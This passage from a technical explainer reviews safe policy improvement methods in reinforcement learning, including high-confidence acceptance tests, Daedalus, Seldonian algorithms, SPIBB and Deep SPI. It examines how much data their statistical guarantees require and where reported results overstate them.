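Mixing also makes the importance weights less extreme. In the 20-decision example from the previous section, it took about 20,000 records to provide as much information as one direct trial. A mixture with α = 0.25 would take the preferred action 60% of the time instead of 90%, and about two records would provide as much information as one trial. However, this mixture is so close to the old policy that it can capture only a small part of the improvement.

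The algorithm chooses α by cross-validation within the search trajectories, which it divides into up to 20 parts. For a given α, it finds the best mixed policy using all the parts but one, scores that policy on the remaining part, and repeats this until each part has been used once for scoring. It then runs a final search on all the search trajectories, using the α with the best average score. The guarantee still holds because none of these steps uses the test records. The procedure takes a lot of computing time because each value of α requires up to 20 separate searches.

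### How many trajectories a single update took

Thomas and colleagues set δ to 0.05 and the floor to an estimate of the initial policy's performance. Their most detailed results for a single update come from Mountain Car, the problem of the underpowered car between two hills. These are averages over 100 repetitions:

| Recorded trajectories | Result of one update |
|---|---|
| 50 | With the exact (capped) bound, the policy never changed |
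| 200 | With the t-test or BCa, the mean return was about 0.6 |
| 900 | With the exact bound, the policy improved |
| 5,000 | With any of the three bounds, the policy was optimal |

Cross-validation reduced the 900 trajectories that the exact bound needed to 400.

The formula explains the failure at 50 trajectories. Only 40 are left for the test, and the smallest cut-off the method allows is 1. With that cut-off, the term containing it lowers the bound by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, even before accounting for variance.

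These numbers are far smaller than the 100,000 Mountain Car trajectories in the evaluation experiment. The initial policy was mediocre, which left room for a large improvement, and a large improvement can clear the floor even with a wide margin of error. The search also targeted policies that the bound could certify. A system that already works well has no large gain left to find, and a few hundred episodes are usually too few to show that a candidate is better.

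### Updating again and again

Thomas and colleagues automate repeated updates with an algorithm called Daedalus. It keeps a list of approved policies, which at first contains only the initial one. In each round, it runs the approved policy with the highest estimated performance for a fixed number of trajectories, adds a fifth of them to the search set and the rest to the test set, then searches for a candidate and tests it as before. If the candidate passes and has a higher estimated performance than every policy on the list, the algorithm adds it to the list and empties the test set.

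After a failed test, the algorithm keeps the test set and adds to it. The guarantee still holds for the next round because the algorithm chooses the next candidate using only the search set, and a failed test changes neither that set nor the policy that runs next.

Each accepted policy makes the next one easier to test. In the 20-decision example, suppose the policy moves from taking the preferred action 50% of the time to 90% in two steps. Testing the step from 50% to 70% takes about 19 records to match the precision of one direct trial. Testing the step from 70% to 90% takes about 33 records from the 70% policy. To match the precision of 600 direct trials at each step, the two steps together need about 31,000 test records, compared with 12 million for the single jump. The two-step approach assumes that the intermediate policy is good enough to pass.

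The Mountain Car results are consistent with this reasoning. With 200 trajectories and either approximate bound, a single update reached a mean return of about 0.6, while repeated updates reached between 0.7 and 0.86.

The floor in these experiments stays at the initial policy's estimated performance. A later policy may therefore be worse than the one it replaces without violating the guarantee, as long as it is no worse than the initial policy. A user who wants each update to preserve earlier gains has to raise the floor after every acceptance, which makes later tests harder to pass.

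### Reusing the test records

Emptying the test set after each acceptance means the next test starts with only a few dozen trajectories. Thomas and colleagues therefore recommend Daedalus2, a variant that never empties the test set, and they used it for all their experiments with repeated updating.

The variant weakens the guarantee indirectly. Suppose that, by luck, an action looks better in the first test set than it is. A candidate that favours the action passes the test, goes into use and produces many new trajectories containing it. The next search uses these trajectories and finds a policy that takes the action even more often. The algorithm then tests this policy partly on the first test set. The new policy is no longer independent of the data used to test it, so its importance-weighted returns can be biased upwards.

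Thomas and colleagues argue that this influence is small and that, with the exact bound, it matters much less than the bound's excessive conservatism. With that bound, the proof still covers Daedalus2 up to the first policy change. After that, the evidence for it is experimental.

The experiments covered Mountain Car, a gridworld and web advertising. In the gridworld, a program crosses a four-by-four grid from corner to corner, losing a point for every step, with a limit of ten steps. In all three problems, the exact bound needed the most trajectories, the t-test fewer, and BCa the fewest. With BCa, the algorithm found improvements from as few as 50 trajectories. Cross-validation helped early on but added little after the first accepted update.

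No policy below the floor passed in the gridworld or advertising runs. In Mountain Car, the error rate was under 0.6% for every version, against the 5% allowed. These results are encouraging, but the error rate also depends on how many candidates were below the floor. If the floor is the performance of a mediocre initial policy, a competent search would propose few such candidates. The low rates therefore don't show how the test would perform on a run of candidates just below the floor.

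The advertising evidence is even weaker, because it comes from only ten runs. If one run in ten contained a bad acceptance, ten runs would show none about 35% of the time. According to Theocharous and colleagues, the simulator allows up to 20 visits per person, and a policy that chooses at random between the two classes of advertisement gets a click on about 0.38% of visits. (Their figures may come from a slightly different version of the simulator, since they place the company in the Fortune 50 and the 2015 paper places it in the Fortune 20.) At that rate, the 40 test trajectories out of the first 50 would contain about three clicks. An approximate bound computed from three clicks is weak support for changing a company's advertising, even if the resulting policies did well in simulation.

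### Ten rounds at 5%

For Daedalus itself, which empties the test set, the probability of accepting a policy below the floor is at most δ in each round. The 2015 paper mistakenly gave the limit for k rounds together as 2δ. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected it to kδ. As with two candidates, the probability of at least one error is at most the sum of the probabilities of each error.

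For ten rounds with δ at 0.05, the limit is therefore 50%, compared with 10% under the original formula. From twenty rounds on, the limit is 100% and guarantees nothing. If the rounds were independent, the probability would be at most 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. But the rounds share search trajectories, and Thomas leaves open whether the 40% limit still holds. Both the 50% and 40% limits are for the worst case, in which all ten candidates are bad.

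To keep the total at 5%, the user can give each of the ten rounds a δ of 0.005. The additional data follow from the formulas for the bounds. This table shows how many times more test trajectories each round needs to keep the same margin of error:

| Rounds sharing a total δ of 0.05 | δ per round | Capped bound | t-test, large samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
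| 100 | 0.0005 | 2.2 | 4.0 |

The t-test's requirement grows faster, although it starts much lower. In both columns, protecting against many more rounds takes fairly little extra data. Using fresh test records for each update adds more. With the capped bound, ten accepted updates need ten separate test sets, each 1.6 times the usual size, for a total of 16 times the test data of a single update. Only the better policies reduce this requirement, because their records carry less extreme weights.

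A user who doesn't know how many rounds there will be can use a decreasing schedule, such as δ/(k(k + 1)) for round k. The total never exceeds δ, however many rounds are run. With δ = 0.05, round 10 gets about 0.00045, compared with 0.005 if δ were divided equally among ten rounds, so a user who knows the number of rounds does better to divide δ equally.

### Testing whenever new data arrive

A company may also want to check a single candidate's bound as records come in and switch to the candidate as soon as the bound clears the floor. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) points out that ordinary confidence intervals are not valid for this. If an analyst computes an ordinary 95% bound after each of ten equal batches, a candidate exactly at the floor has roughly a 17% chance of passing at least once. This is below the 50% limit for ten rounds because the ten tests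 are of the same candidate and share most of their records. The chance approaches 100% if the analyst keeps checking indefinitely.

A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that holds for all of them together. For lower bounds Lₙ on a candidate's performance ρ, the two requirements are

ordinary bound: for each n, Pr(Lₙ ≤ ρ) ≥ 1 − δ

confidence sequence: Pr(Lₙ ≤ ρ for every n) ≥ 1 − δ.

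The second requirement makes it valid to stop at any time. Applying Hoeffding's inequality at every n with the decreasing schedule above gives a crude sequence. For a candidate that runs directly, the allowance for error after 600 trajectories is about 0.115, compared with 0.05 for a single planned test.

Better constructions lose much less. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* uses one that adds up how far each new estimate falls from the average of the earlier ones, so it can give tighter bounds when the estimates vary little. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) reports that, in experiments, its sequences came fairly close to existing intervals that hold only approximately or only at one sample size.

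These sequences allow the policy that produces the records to change in response to earlier results, which suits repeated updating. However, that policy must keep choosing actions at random. Some widely used learning algorithms always take the action with the highest upper confidence bound, so their records cannot be used to evaluate a policy that would have acted differently.

All three papers deal with *contextual bandits*, where each episode is a single decision. This setting covers choosing one advertisement for one visit, but not a course of treatment. A confidence sequence also stays valid under repeated checks only if the policy was chosen in advance. If each round tests a new candidate, each candidate needs its own sequence and its own share of δ.

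### The same test for other requirements

The procedure of search, single test and "no solution found" has become the pattern for a wider class of methods called *Seldonian algorithms*, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. Thomas and others set out the general form in *Preventing Undesirable Behavior of Intelligent Machines*, published in *Science* in 2019. The user writes a function g that is positive when a solution behaves in an undesirable way, and the algorithm must satisfy

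Pr(g(returned solution) > 0) ≤ δ.

High Confidence Policy Improvement is the case where g(π) = ρ⁻ − ρ(π), so the undesirable behaviour is falling below the performance floor ρ⁻. A different g can limit dangerously low blood sugar under an insulin policy.

A user can impose several requirements at once, each with its own test, and accept a candidate only if it passes them all. A candidate that violates one requirement is then accepted with probability at most δ, however many other tests there are, because it must still pass the test for that requirement. Errors accumulate when passing any one of several tests is enough, as when a user tests several candidates. Adding requirements does lead to fewer acceptances, since a good candidate has more chances to fail.

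### A driving policy trained in simulation

In *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability*, Hu, Yan and colleagues (2024) trained a self-driving car in a traffic simulator and built the acceptance test into the training. Their policy receives the positions and speeds of the car and six surrounding vehicles, and sets the car's acceleration and front-wheel angle. The reward combines speed, comfort, distance from other vehicles and a penalty for collisions.

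In each round, the current policy generates 39 trajectories. A learning algorithm uses 13 of them to propose a candidate policy, and the test uses the other 26. The candidate replaces the current policy if the BCa lower bound on its performance, at 90% confidence, is above the current policy's estimated performance. If the candidate is accepted, the program discards all the old trajectories; otherwise, it keeps them and collects more.

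They compared the result with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy without such a test, and with a rule-based driver:

| Situation | Final return compared with PPO | Success rate compared with PPO | Success rate compared with rule-based driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck cuts in from 15 metres ahead | 44.7% higher | 20 points higher | 73 points higher |
| Vehicle 10 metres ahead brakes hard | 108.2% higher | equal | 100 points higher |
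| Congested motorway | 64.4% higher | 21 points higher | 10 points higher |

The success rate is the share of 100 test episodes without a collision. In the motorway test, the car also had to cover at least 1,000 metres for an episode to count as a success. Both learned policies in that test could fall back on the rule-based driver whenever it would do better.

Hu and colleagues also tried confidence levels of 70% and 80% in the two emergencies. At higher confidence levels, the policy changed less often and improved more steadily. This is the expected trade-off, and it suggests that the test was useful during training.

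They go further and claim that performance improves "monotonically", meaning with every update, but the test cannot guarantee this. At 90% confidence, each round allows up to a 10% chance of accepting a worse policy, so after ten rounds the upper bound on the chance of having accepted at least one reaches 100%. The test also ignores the error in the floor, which is estimated from the same 26 or more trajectories. A better test would directly bound the difference in performance between the two policies. It would average (w − 1)G over the trajectories, where w is a trajectory's importance weight and G is its return. The expected value of (w − 1)G is the candidate's performance minus the current policy's.

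The scaling of returns creates another risk. Thomas and colleagues rescale returns to between 0 and 1, so a trajectory with a tiny weight counts as nearly the worst result. Hu and colleagues use a range of −1 to 1, which puts such a trajectory near the middle. If the current policy scores below 0, a candidate that behaves very differently could pass only because none of the recorded trajectories resembles what it would do. The learning algorithm makes this less likely by limiting the size of each change, but small changes at each step can still multiply into extreme weights over a long drive.

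A floor on total return also allows individual components of the return to get worse. Early in training, the accepted policies gained speed but lost comfort and distance from other vehicles, and in the emergencies the final policy still scored below the rule-based driver on both. Separate Seldonian requirements for collisions and for distance would have ruled out such trade-offs, but progress would have been slower.

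### Inventory rules written by a language model

*InvEvolve* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write rules for how much stock shops and warehouses should order. The rules are short programs, which are screened with confidence bounds before use. Testing is easier here than in the other applications because customers' demand mostly doesn't depend on how much a shop orders. A computer can therefore run any rule on past demand and calculate what it would have cost, without importance weights. When a shelf is empty, however, sales no longer reveal demand, so for the retail data *InvEvolve* estimates the missing part with a statistical model.

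At the start of each period, a manager chooses one of five classical rules as the reference. The language model then proposes new rules one at a time, with the results of earlier proposals in its prompt. A proposal must pass two comparisons to become the leading rule. The lower bound on its saving against the reference must exceed an allowance for changes in future demand, and the lower bound on its saving against the current leader must exceed that allowance plus a minimum improvement. At the end, the system deploys the rule with the highest upper bound among those that passed the comparison with the reference. If none passed, the system keeps the reference rule.

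The same test is applied to many candidates here, so Huang and colleagues divide δ among all the possible comparisons. The five classical rules and the one from the previous period need up to five comparisons with the reference, and each proposal needs up to two more, so 60 proposals bring the total to as many as 125. If the total δ is 0.05 and the margin of error is a tenth of the largest possible saving, their formula requires about 1,700 replayed demand histories for 125 comparisons, which is 2.3 times the roughly 740 required for one.

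More proposals also raise the chance of finding a rule that passes. If each proposal has a probability of at least q of being good enough, the probability of a valid improvement within J proposals is at least

1 − δ − (1 − q)ᴶ.

With q = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this is 35% for 10 proposals and 90% for 60. The formula can help a user decide how long to search, though in practice nobody knows q.

Dividing δ is not enough if the language model learns from the records that will test its next proposal. The proof therefore assumes that each comparison uses replayed data that are fresh, given everything the model has already learned. The paper warns that freshness is a separate design requirement if the same histories guide and test the proposals. In the experiments, the language model repeatedly scored and tuned its rules on one stretch of past demand, usually 100 or 365 days long, and the margins came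 from an adjusted formula for short histories. The results are therefore evidence about how well the rules work, but they don't confirm the stated confidence.

In the experiments, a rule succeeded if it had a lower cost than the best of the five classical rules over the next 30 days, which the language model had not seen. On synthetic demand, the trained system succeeded in 25 of 30 cases (83%), and the same language model without training succeeded in 13. The successful rules cut costs by 15.9% on average. The trained system's five failures are not necessarily errors in the sense of δ, because a rule can be at least as good as the reference without beating the best classical rule.

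The 83% is probably somewhat too high. Huang and colleagues measured success on these 30 cases at several stages of training. The rate rose to 83%, then fell to 67% with further training, and they report results for the best stage. If they used these measurements to choose that stage, they picked the highest of several noisy results on the test cases, which is the multiple comparisons problem again, this time across training stages.

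The retail test is more convincing because it uses different data, drawn from 2.6 million real shop transactions. The system succeeded in 20 of 30 cases, with an average saving of 9.2% in those 20. Two neural-network methods succeeded in 16 and 11 cases. With only 30 cases, the system's lead over the better of these two methods could easily be due to chance.

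## Changing behaviour only where the records are sufficient

The acceptance test accepts or rejects a policy as a whole. A hospital may have thousands of records of a common illness and only a handful of a rare one. If a candidate policy changes the treatment of both, uncertainty about the rare illness can make the whole policy fail, and the hospital then loses the well-supported change for the common illness too. A second family of methods works state by state, estimating a model of the environment from the records and keeping the baseline's behaviour wherever the model is unreliable.

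### Comparing both policies in the same environment

*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) starts from a model that estimates the probability of every next state for each state s and action a. The absolute differences between the estimated and true probabilities add up to no more than a limit, e(s, a). Many environments fit within these limits, and nobody knows which of them is the true one.

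The standard test takes the candidate's performance in the environment that is worst for it and compares that with the baseline's performance in the environment that is best for the baseline. These may be two different environments, and at most one of them is real. Petrik and colleagues compare the two policies in the same environment instead. They look for the policy π that maximises

min over all allowed environments M of [ρ(π, M) − ρ(baseline, M)],

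where ρ(π, M) is the performance of π in environment M. They call this minimising *robust baseline regret*. The baseline itself scores exactly 0, so the best score is never negative, and the chosen policy is at least as good as the baseline in every allowed environment.

An example from the paper has two possible environments:

| Policy | Return in environment 1 | Return in environment 2 | Smallest advantage over the baseline |
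|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| A | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A or B with equal probability | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The mixture beats the baseline by 0.5 whichever environment is real. The standard test would reject it because its worst result (1.5) is below the baseline's best (2). The test would also reject the baseline as a replacement for itself. The search has to include policies that choose at random because, in this example, neither A nor B alone guarantees any gain.

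The drawback is that the smallest advantage a policy could have over the baseline is hard to compute, even for one given policy, because both policies' returns depend on the same unknown probabilities. Petrik and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Their approximation assumes that the model has no error for the actions the baseline takes. The baseline's performance is then a known constant, and a computer can efficiently maximise the candidate's worst-case performance. They justify the assumption by arguing that the baseline usually produced the records, so its own actions are the best documented, and that errors often shift both policies' returns in the same direction.

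Laroche and colleagues object that if the baseline takes every action at least occasionally, the assumption implies that the whole model is free of error, and the method becomes ordinary learning that trusts the model everywhere. The objection is fair for baselines that choose actions at random, though the original algorithm was meant for a baseline that always takes the same action in a given state. Laroche and colleagues also say that the approximation keeps its guarantee only with a further safety test, which failed consistently in their experiments.

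### Counting each state and action

Their own method, *safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping* (SPIBB), replaces the hard optimisation with a rule based on counts:

1. Count how often each pair of a state and an action occurs in the records.
2. Mark every pair whose count is below a threshold, written N∧ ("N-wedge").
3. Estimate the environment by taking, for each pair, the observed frequency of each next state and the average reward.
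4. In this estimated environment, find the best policy among those that take every marked action exactly as often as the baseline does.

Step 4 uses policy iteration, a standard procedure. It computes the expected return of each action under the current policy, then moves all the free probability in each state to the best unmarked action. It repeats this until the policy stops changing. The constraint adds very little computing time.

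Suppose the records contain 40 visits to some state, and the threshold is 10:

| Action | Baseline probability | Count | Estimated return | Ordinary learning | SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 24 | 0.40 | 0% | 0% |
| B | 35% | 14 | 0.55 | 0% | 95% |
| C | 5% | 2 | 0.90 | 100% | 5% |

Ordinary learning would always take C because of its two good results. SPIBB keeps C at 5% and gives B the 95% that the baseline divided between A and B. This misses most of the gain if C is as good as it looks, but if C is terrible, the new policy takes it no more often in this state than the baseline did.

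SPIBB can change a policy completely in one state and leave it unchanged in another, whereas the mixing that Thomas and colleagues use, described in the previous section, keeps the same fraction of the old policy in every state. SPIBB needs the baseline's action probabilities, as importance sampling does, but it also needs a recorded state that contains everything relevant to what happens afterwards.

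### How many visits the theorem requires

The simplest guarantee covers a data set in which every pair is common. If each pair of a state and an action occurs at least

N∧ = [8V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²)] × ln(2|S||A|2^|S| / δ)

times, then with probability at least 1 − δ the best policy in the estimated environment is no more than ζ below the true optimum. It is therefore also no more than ζ below the baseline. Here ζ (zeta) is the margin, meaning the loss against the baseline that the guarantee still permits. V is the largest possible size of a return, γ is the discount factor, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Laroche and colleagues derive this condition from a bound by Petrik and colleagues on the loss from trusting an imperfect model.

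Real records rarely cover every pair, and SPIBB's main theorem removes that requirement. For any threshold N∧, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy is no more than ζ below the baseline, where

ζ = [4V / (1 − γ)] × √( (2/N∧) × ln(2|S||A|2^|S| / δ) ) − (estimated gain).

The estimated gain is how much better the new policy performs than the baseline in the estimated environment. A larger estimated gain reduces the margin, so the theorem can in principle guarantee an improvement.

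The theorem can ignore the rare pairs, even though the new policy still takes those actions, because the proof treats a common action and any rare actions that the new policy then copies from the baseline as one longer action. The records contain at least N∧ outcomes of each longer action, so the rare pairs don't need separate estimates. This argument works only if the baseline generated the records, because records from another policy would not match the behaviour that the new policy copies.

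The main test problem in the paper is a grid of 25 squares with four actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and returns between 0 and 1. With a margin of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05, the factors in the first formula are:

- V²/ζ² = 100. Halving the margin requires four times as many visits.
- 1/(1 − γ)² = 400. The quantity 1/(1 − γ), here 20, is roughly the number of future steps that matter, and model errors can accumulate over all of them.
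- The logarithm is 25.6. The number of pairs and the failure probability account for 8.3 of this. The other 17.3 comes from 2^|S|, which is there because the proof limits the error for every possible set of next states.
- The constant is 8.

Multiplying these factors gives about 8.2 million required visits to every pair. The grid has 100 pairs, so the records would need at least 820 million steps. The largest data sets in the experiments had 10,000 trajectories, and the baseline's performance on the grid corresponds to reaching the goal in about 18 steps.

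Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% adds only 6% to the number of visits required, as with the simpler bounds. Problem size matters far more. With 1,000 states instead of 25, there would be forty times as many state-action pairs, and each would need about 226 million visits. Still, the requirement grows with the square of the horizon, whereas the number of records needed for importance sampling can grow exponentially with episode length.

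The two results have different constants. Leaving out the estimated gain and solving the theorem for N∧ changes the 8 to 32, which raises the gridworld requirement to about 32.8 million visits. The difference comes from a factor of 2 in one step of the proof. Laroche and colleagues suspect that this factor is unnecessary but have not proved it. Removing it would bring the constant back to 8.

### The thresholds used in practice

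Most of the reported experiments use thresholds between 5 and 20. For the gridworld at 95% confidence, the theorem gives these margins before subtracting the estimated gain:

| Threshold N∧ | Limit on the error of the transition probabilities | Margin ζ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.2 | 256 |
| 20 | 1.6 | 128 |
| 1,000 | 0.23 | 18 |
| 1 million | 0.007 | 0.57 |
| 8.2 million | 0.0025 | 0.20 |
| 32.8 million | 0.00125 | 0.10 |

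The baseline's performance in this problem is 0.4, and no return is below 0, so no policy can do worse than the baseline by more than 0.4. A margin of 128 therefore rules out nothing. At a threshold of 5, even the limit on the transition probabilities rules out nothing, because two probability distributions cannot differ by more than 2 in total. The margin first falls below 0.4 at about 2 million visits, or about 0.9 million if the estimated gain is 0.2, the largest true gain possible here.

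So the thresholds that people use provide no numerical guarantee. The rule still prevents the algorithm from building a new policy on an action it has seen only once or twice, but whether 5, 10 or 20 records are enough has to be tested by experiment. The 2^|S| term is one obvious reason for the gap between theory and practice, since an action in the grid can lead to only a few neighbouring squares. The next section describes tighter thresholds that use this structure.

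### A relaxed version without the proof

Laroche and colleagues also tried a relaxed version of SPIBB that may take a marked action less often than the baseline does, but never more often. In the three-action example, where C's estimated return is 0.90, both versions take C 5% of the time. If the two records of C had given an estimated return of 0.10 instead, SPIBB would still take C 5% of the time, while the relaxed version would always take B.

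The proof no longer applies to the relaxed version, because C's two bad results may be bad luck and the baseline may have been right to use C. The relaxed version also stops collecting records of the actions it drops, which may matter if the policy is updated again. However, a reasonable baseline tends to give poor actions little probability, so a rare action that also looks poor in the records probably is poor.

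### A hundred thousand repetitions on a small grid

In the gridworld, a program has to cross from the bottom left corner to the top right, where it receives the only reward. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 75%, sideways with probability 20% and backwards with probability 5%. The baseline's performance is 0.4, and the best possible policy's is 0.6.

For each of ten data sizes, from 10 to 10,000 trajectories, Laroche and colleagues generated a data set, trained a policy with each method and computed each policy's true performance. They did this 100,000 times. They report the mean over all runs and the 1% *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which is the mean over the worst 1% of runs, here the worst 1,000. If the CVaR is above the baseline's performance, fewer than 1% of the runs produced a policy worse than the baseline.

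| Method | Mean of all runs | Mean of the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary batch learning, which trusts the model everywhere | Above the baseline, well below the optimum | Poor, at times even with very large data sets |
| Acceptance test with importance sampling | Cautious with little data, slightly better than ordinary learning with more | Nearly safe |
| Worst-case optimisation in the model | Worse than ordinary learning | Too low to appear on the graph |
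| Penalty on rarely recorded actions | Among the two best | Below the baseline with small data sets |
| SPIBB | Slightly behind the two best | Safe, except at low thresholds with 10 trajectories |
| Relaxed SPIBB | Among the two best | Above the baseline |

Ordinary learning, surprisingly, remains dangerous even with thousands of trajectories. The baseline takes some actions very rarely, so even a large data set contains state-action pairs that it has tried only once or twice. If one of those attempts happened to go well, the action looks excellent in the estimated environment when it isn't, and the algorithm favours it. More data can make this worse for a while. In these experiments, the algorithm gave actions missing from the records the lowest possible value, so it avoided them, but a single lucky record is enough to make such an action attractive. This helps explain why the average performance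 of ordinary learning did not rise steadily with the amount of data.

Worst-case optimisation failed for the opposite reason. The records were sparse near the goal and densest in the middle of the grid, where they left little doubt that the program would earn nothing, so the policy with the best worst case stayed in the middle. The method's own safety test would have rejected that policy every time and kept the baseline. Comparing the policy with the baseline in the same environment would also have revealed the problem, since the baseline does go to the goal.

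The penalty method subtracts κ/√count from the estimated reward of each action. In theory κ should be about 100 for this problem, but the version that performed well used 0.003. At 0.004 the policies began to avoid the goal, and at 0.002 they were about as risky as those from ordinary learning. SPIBB is easier to tune because raising its threshold makes it steadily more cautious. With a threshold of 20, both versions of SPIBB were safe and still came close to the optimum on large data sets.

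The benchmark results for the acceptance test tell us little about the single test at 95% confidence that Thomas and colleagues proposed. Laroche and colleagues generated eleven mixtures of a learned policy and the baseline, computed a t-test bound for each on the same held-out records and returned the mixture with the highest bound. Repeated comparisons of this kind inflate errors. Laroche and colleagues also chose a failure probability of 0.9, a confidence level of 10%, because it gave the best compromise between mean performance and safety. A single test at 95% confidence would probably have kept the baseline far more often on data sets of this size.

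Another experiment deliberately broke the assumption that the baseline had collected the records. The baseline stayed the same, but the records came from a policy that chose every action equally often. Both versions still clearly outperformed the other methods in the worst 1% of runs. They were not completely safe with thresholds of 10 or less and at most 20 trajectories, and the relaxed version did slightly worse than the strict one. That fits the explanation above, since an action's rarity in these records doesn't depend on how often the baseline chooses it. Ordinary learning became safe from 100 trajectories, because random choices leave few state-action pairs with only one or two records.

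### Weak and strong baselines

A single grid could suit one method by chance, so Laroche and colleagues repeated the comparison on randomly generated environments with four actions and 25 or 50 states (the paper gives both numbers). They built baselines of nine strengths, from a tenth to nine tenths of the way between a random policy and the best one.

With the weakest baseline, almost any change was an improvement, and ordinary learning and the penalty method outperformed SPIBB both on average and in their worst runs. SPIBB was too conservative on small data sets but caught up on larger ones. A user who knows that the present policy is poor therefore has little reason to copy it.

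With the strongest baseline, the relaxed version of SPIBB had the best average, followed by the penalty method, strict SPIBB and ordinary learning, all fairly close together. The methods differed more clearly in their worst 1% of runs, where only the two versions of SPIBB counted as safe. The standard for "safe" was generous. On the scale of these tests, the baseline scores 0 and the best policy scores 1, and Laroche and colleagues describe a score of −0.5 as still good. Because the baseline was so close to the optimum, a policy with that score is worse than the baseline by only 5% of the distance between a random policy and the best one.

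They add that the theorem predicts such a loss, since it allows a margin. But at the threshold of 10 used in this comparison, that margin is above 180 on a scale from 0 to 1, so any loss would be compatible with the theorem. The better evidence is that raising the threshold removed the losses and still left some improvement over the baseline.

These baselines matter most in practice, because a company or hospital that asks for a guarantee usually has a policy that already works. The thresholds also carried over reasonably well from one problem to another. But the researchers could see which thresholds were safe by measuring true performance thousands of times. Someone with one real data set has to choose a threshold without that information, unless they have a good simulator.

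### A helicopter and states that never repeat

Counting works only if states recur. In a simulated helicopter task from the same paper, the state is two position coordinates and two velocities, all continuous, so no exact state appears twice. The helicopter has nine actions, because it can accelerate, brake or coast in each of two directions. The reward is up to 10 for landing near a target and −1 for a bad landing or for exceeding the maximum speed.

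Laroche and colleagues replaced the counts with *pseudo-counts*. Each recorded step with the same action adds 1 minus its distance from the current state, or nothing if the distance is more than 1. For example, a record at distance 0.2 counts as 0.8 of a visit. Their SPIBB-DQN algorithm combines pseudo-counts with DQN, which uses a neural network to estimate the return of each action. Where the pseudo-count is below the threshold, SPIBB-DQN calculates returns as if the policy will act as the baseline does, so the imagined benefits of an action that has hardly been tried never raise a state's estimated value.

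The data sets contained 10,000, 20,000 or 30,000 steps. Plain DQN's policies were much worse than the baseline on average, and the mean of its worst 10% of runs was as low as the task allows. SPIBB-DQN did better than the baseline on average with every threshold from 1 upwards, and from a threshold of 8 it also did better in the worst 10% of runs.

In a preliminary test on a single data set, plain DQN produced very different policies depending only on the random numbers used in training, while SPIBB-DQN was stable from a threshold of 4. A neural network can therefore learn either a good or a bad policy from the same records.

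The helicopter evidence is weaker than the evidence from the grids. Each combination of threshold and data size had 300 runs, but these came from only 20 data sets with 15 training runs on each, so a few unlucky data sets could account for most of the worst 10% of runs. The theorem does not apply to the helicopter because it assumes a finite number of states. The pseudo-count also assumes that states separated by a small physical distance are similar. That is plausible for a helicopter, but two patients with nearly identical measurements can need different treatments.

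### An error budget instead of a threshold

A hard threshold treats 9 records and 10 records very differently. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, let the policy change a little even where records are few. Each state gets a budget ε, and the new policy π has to satisfy

Σ over actions a of e(s, a) × |π(a | s) − baseline(a | s)| ≤ ε.

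The error e(s, a) shrinks as the square root of the count grows, so changes to rarely tried actions use up the budget faster. SPIBB is the special case in which the error is infinite for marked pairs and the same small number for all others.

If the error in the three-action example is 1/√count and the budget is 0.2, each unit of probability moved from A to B counts 0.47 against the budget, and each unit moved from A to C counts 0.91. The budget therefore allows a shift of 42 percentage points to B or 22 points to C. Since C's estimated return is so much higher, the second option looks better, and C's probability rises from 5% to 27% on the basis of two records. A smaller budget would allow a smaller shift, but the soft method still lets the policy raise the probability of an action with few records, which SPIBB forbids.

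Nadjahi and colleagues prove two guarantees for this approach. One applies to policies whose actions in every state are on average at least as good as the baseline's, as judged in the estimated environment and assuming the baseline takes over afterwards. Such a policy loses at most εV/(1 − γ). For the gridworld, a margin of 0.1 gives a budget of 0.005. Under the error formula from the proof, the policy could then move only about a quarter of a percentage point of probability from A to B. Moving half of the probability would take about 660,000 records of each action.

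The other guarantee covers a full search over policies, but it also assumes that the average error across the situations an action leads to is less than 1/γ times the error at the action itself. In the gridworld, 1/γ is about 1.05. Suppose an action with 100 records leads equally often to four states that nothing else leads to. Each state then has about 25 records and twice the error, so the assumption fails. The bound also grows with the cube of the horizon, whereas SPIBB's margin grows in proportion to it. Although its theory is weaker, the soft method did better than SPIBB in the experiments, both on average and in safety. It also outperformed the competing methods on a navigation task with a neural network.

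### Deep SPI and learned models

Video games and camera images are harder to handle than the helicopter because a program first has to learn which features of the image matter. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) calls the counts that SPIBB requires "gigantic" and instead studies *online* learning, in which the program repeatedly runs its current policy and updates it using the new experience. A neural network compresses each image into a short description, and a *world model* predicts the next description and the reward.

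A maze with two corridors illustrates one danger. At the end of either corridor, moving right earns a small reward. Moving up earns a large reward in the top corridor but a far larger penalty in the bottom one, which the program rarely enters. As long as the policy always moves right, the two end squares are equally valuable, so the network may represent them the same way. The program then cannot learn to move up in one and right in the other. In the experiment, the standard algorithm, PPO, merged the two squares and reached a return of about 4.8, while Deep SPI kept them distinct and reached about 8.

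The theorem requires the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one to stay between 2 − C and C, where C must be less than 1/γ. With a discount factor of 0.95, an action that the policy takes 50% of the time must stay between about 47% and 53% after one update. Within that range, the new policy's true gain is at least the gain predicted by the world model minus a margin that increases with the model's average prediction error, the average episode length and the size of the policy change.

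This approach can be used for images because its theorem needs only the average error over the situations that the current policy meets, whereas SPIBB's theorem needs a limit on the error for every common pair separately. However, every update must be small, even in states with many records, where SPIBB could change the policy completely. The theorem also refers to the true average errors, which a program can only estimate from samples. An additional theorem in the appendix uses confidence bounds to allow for this.

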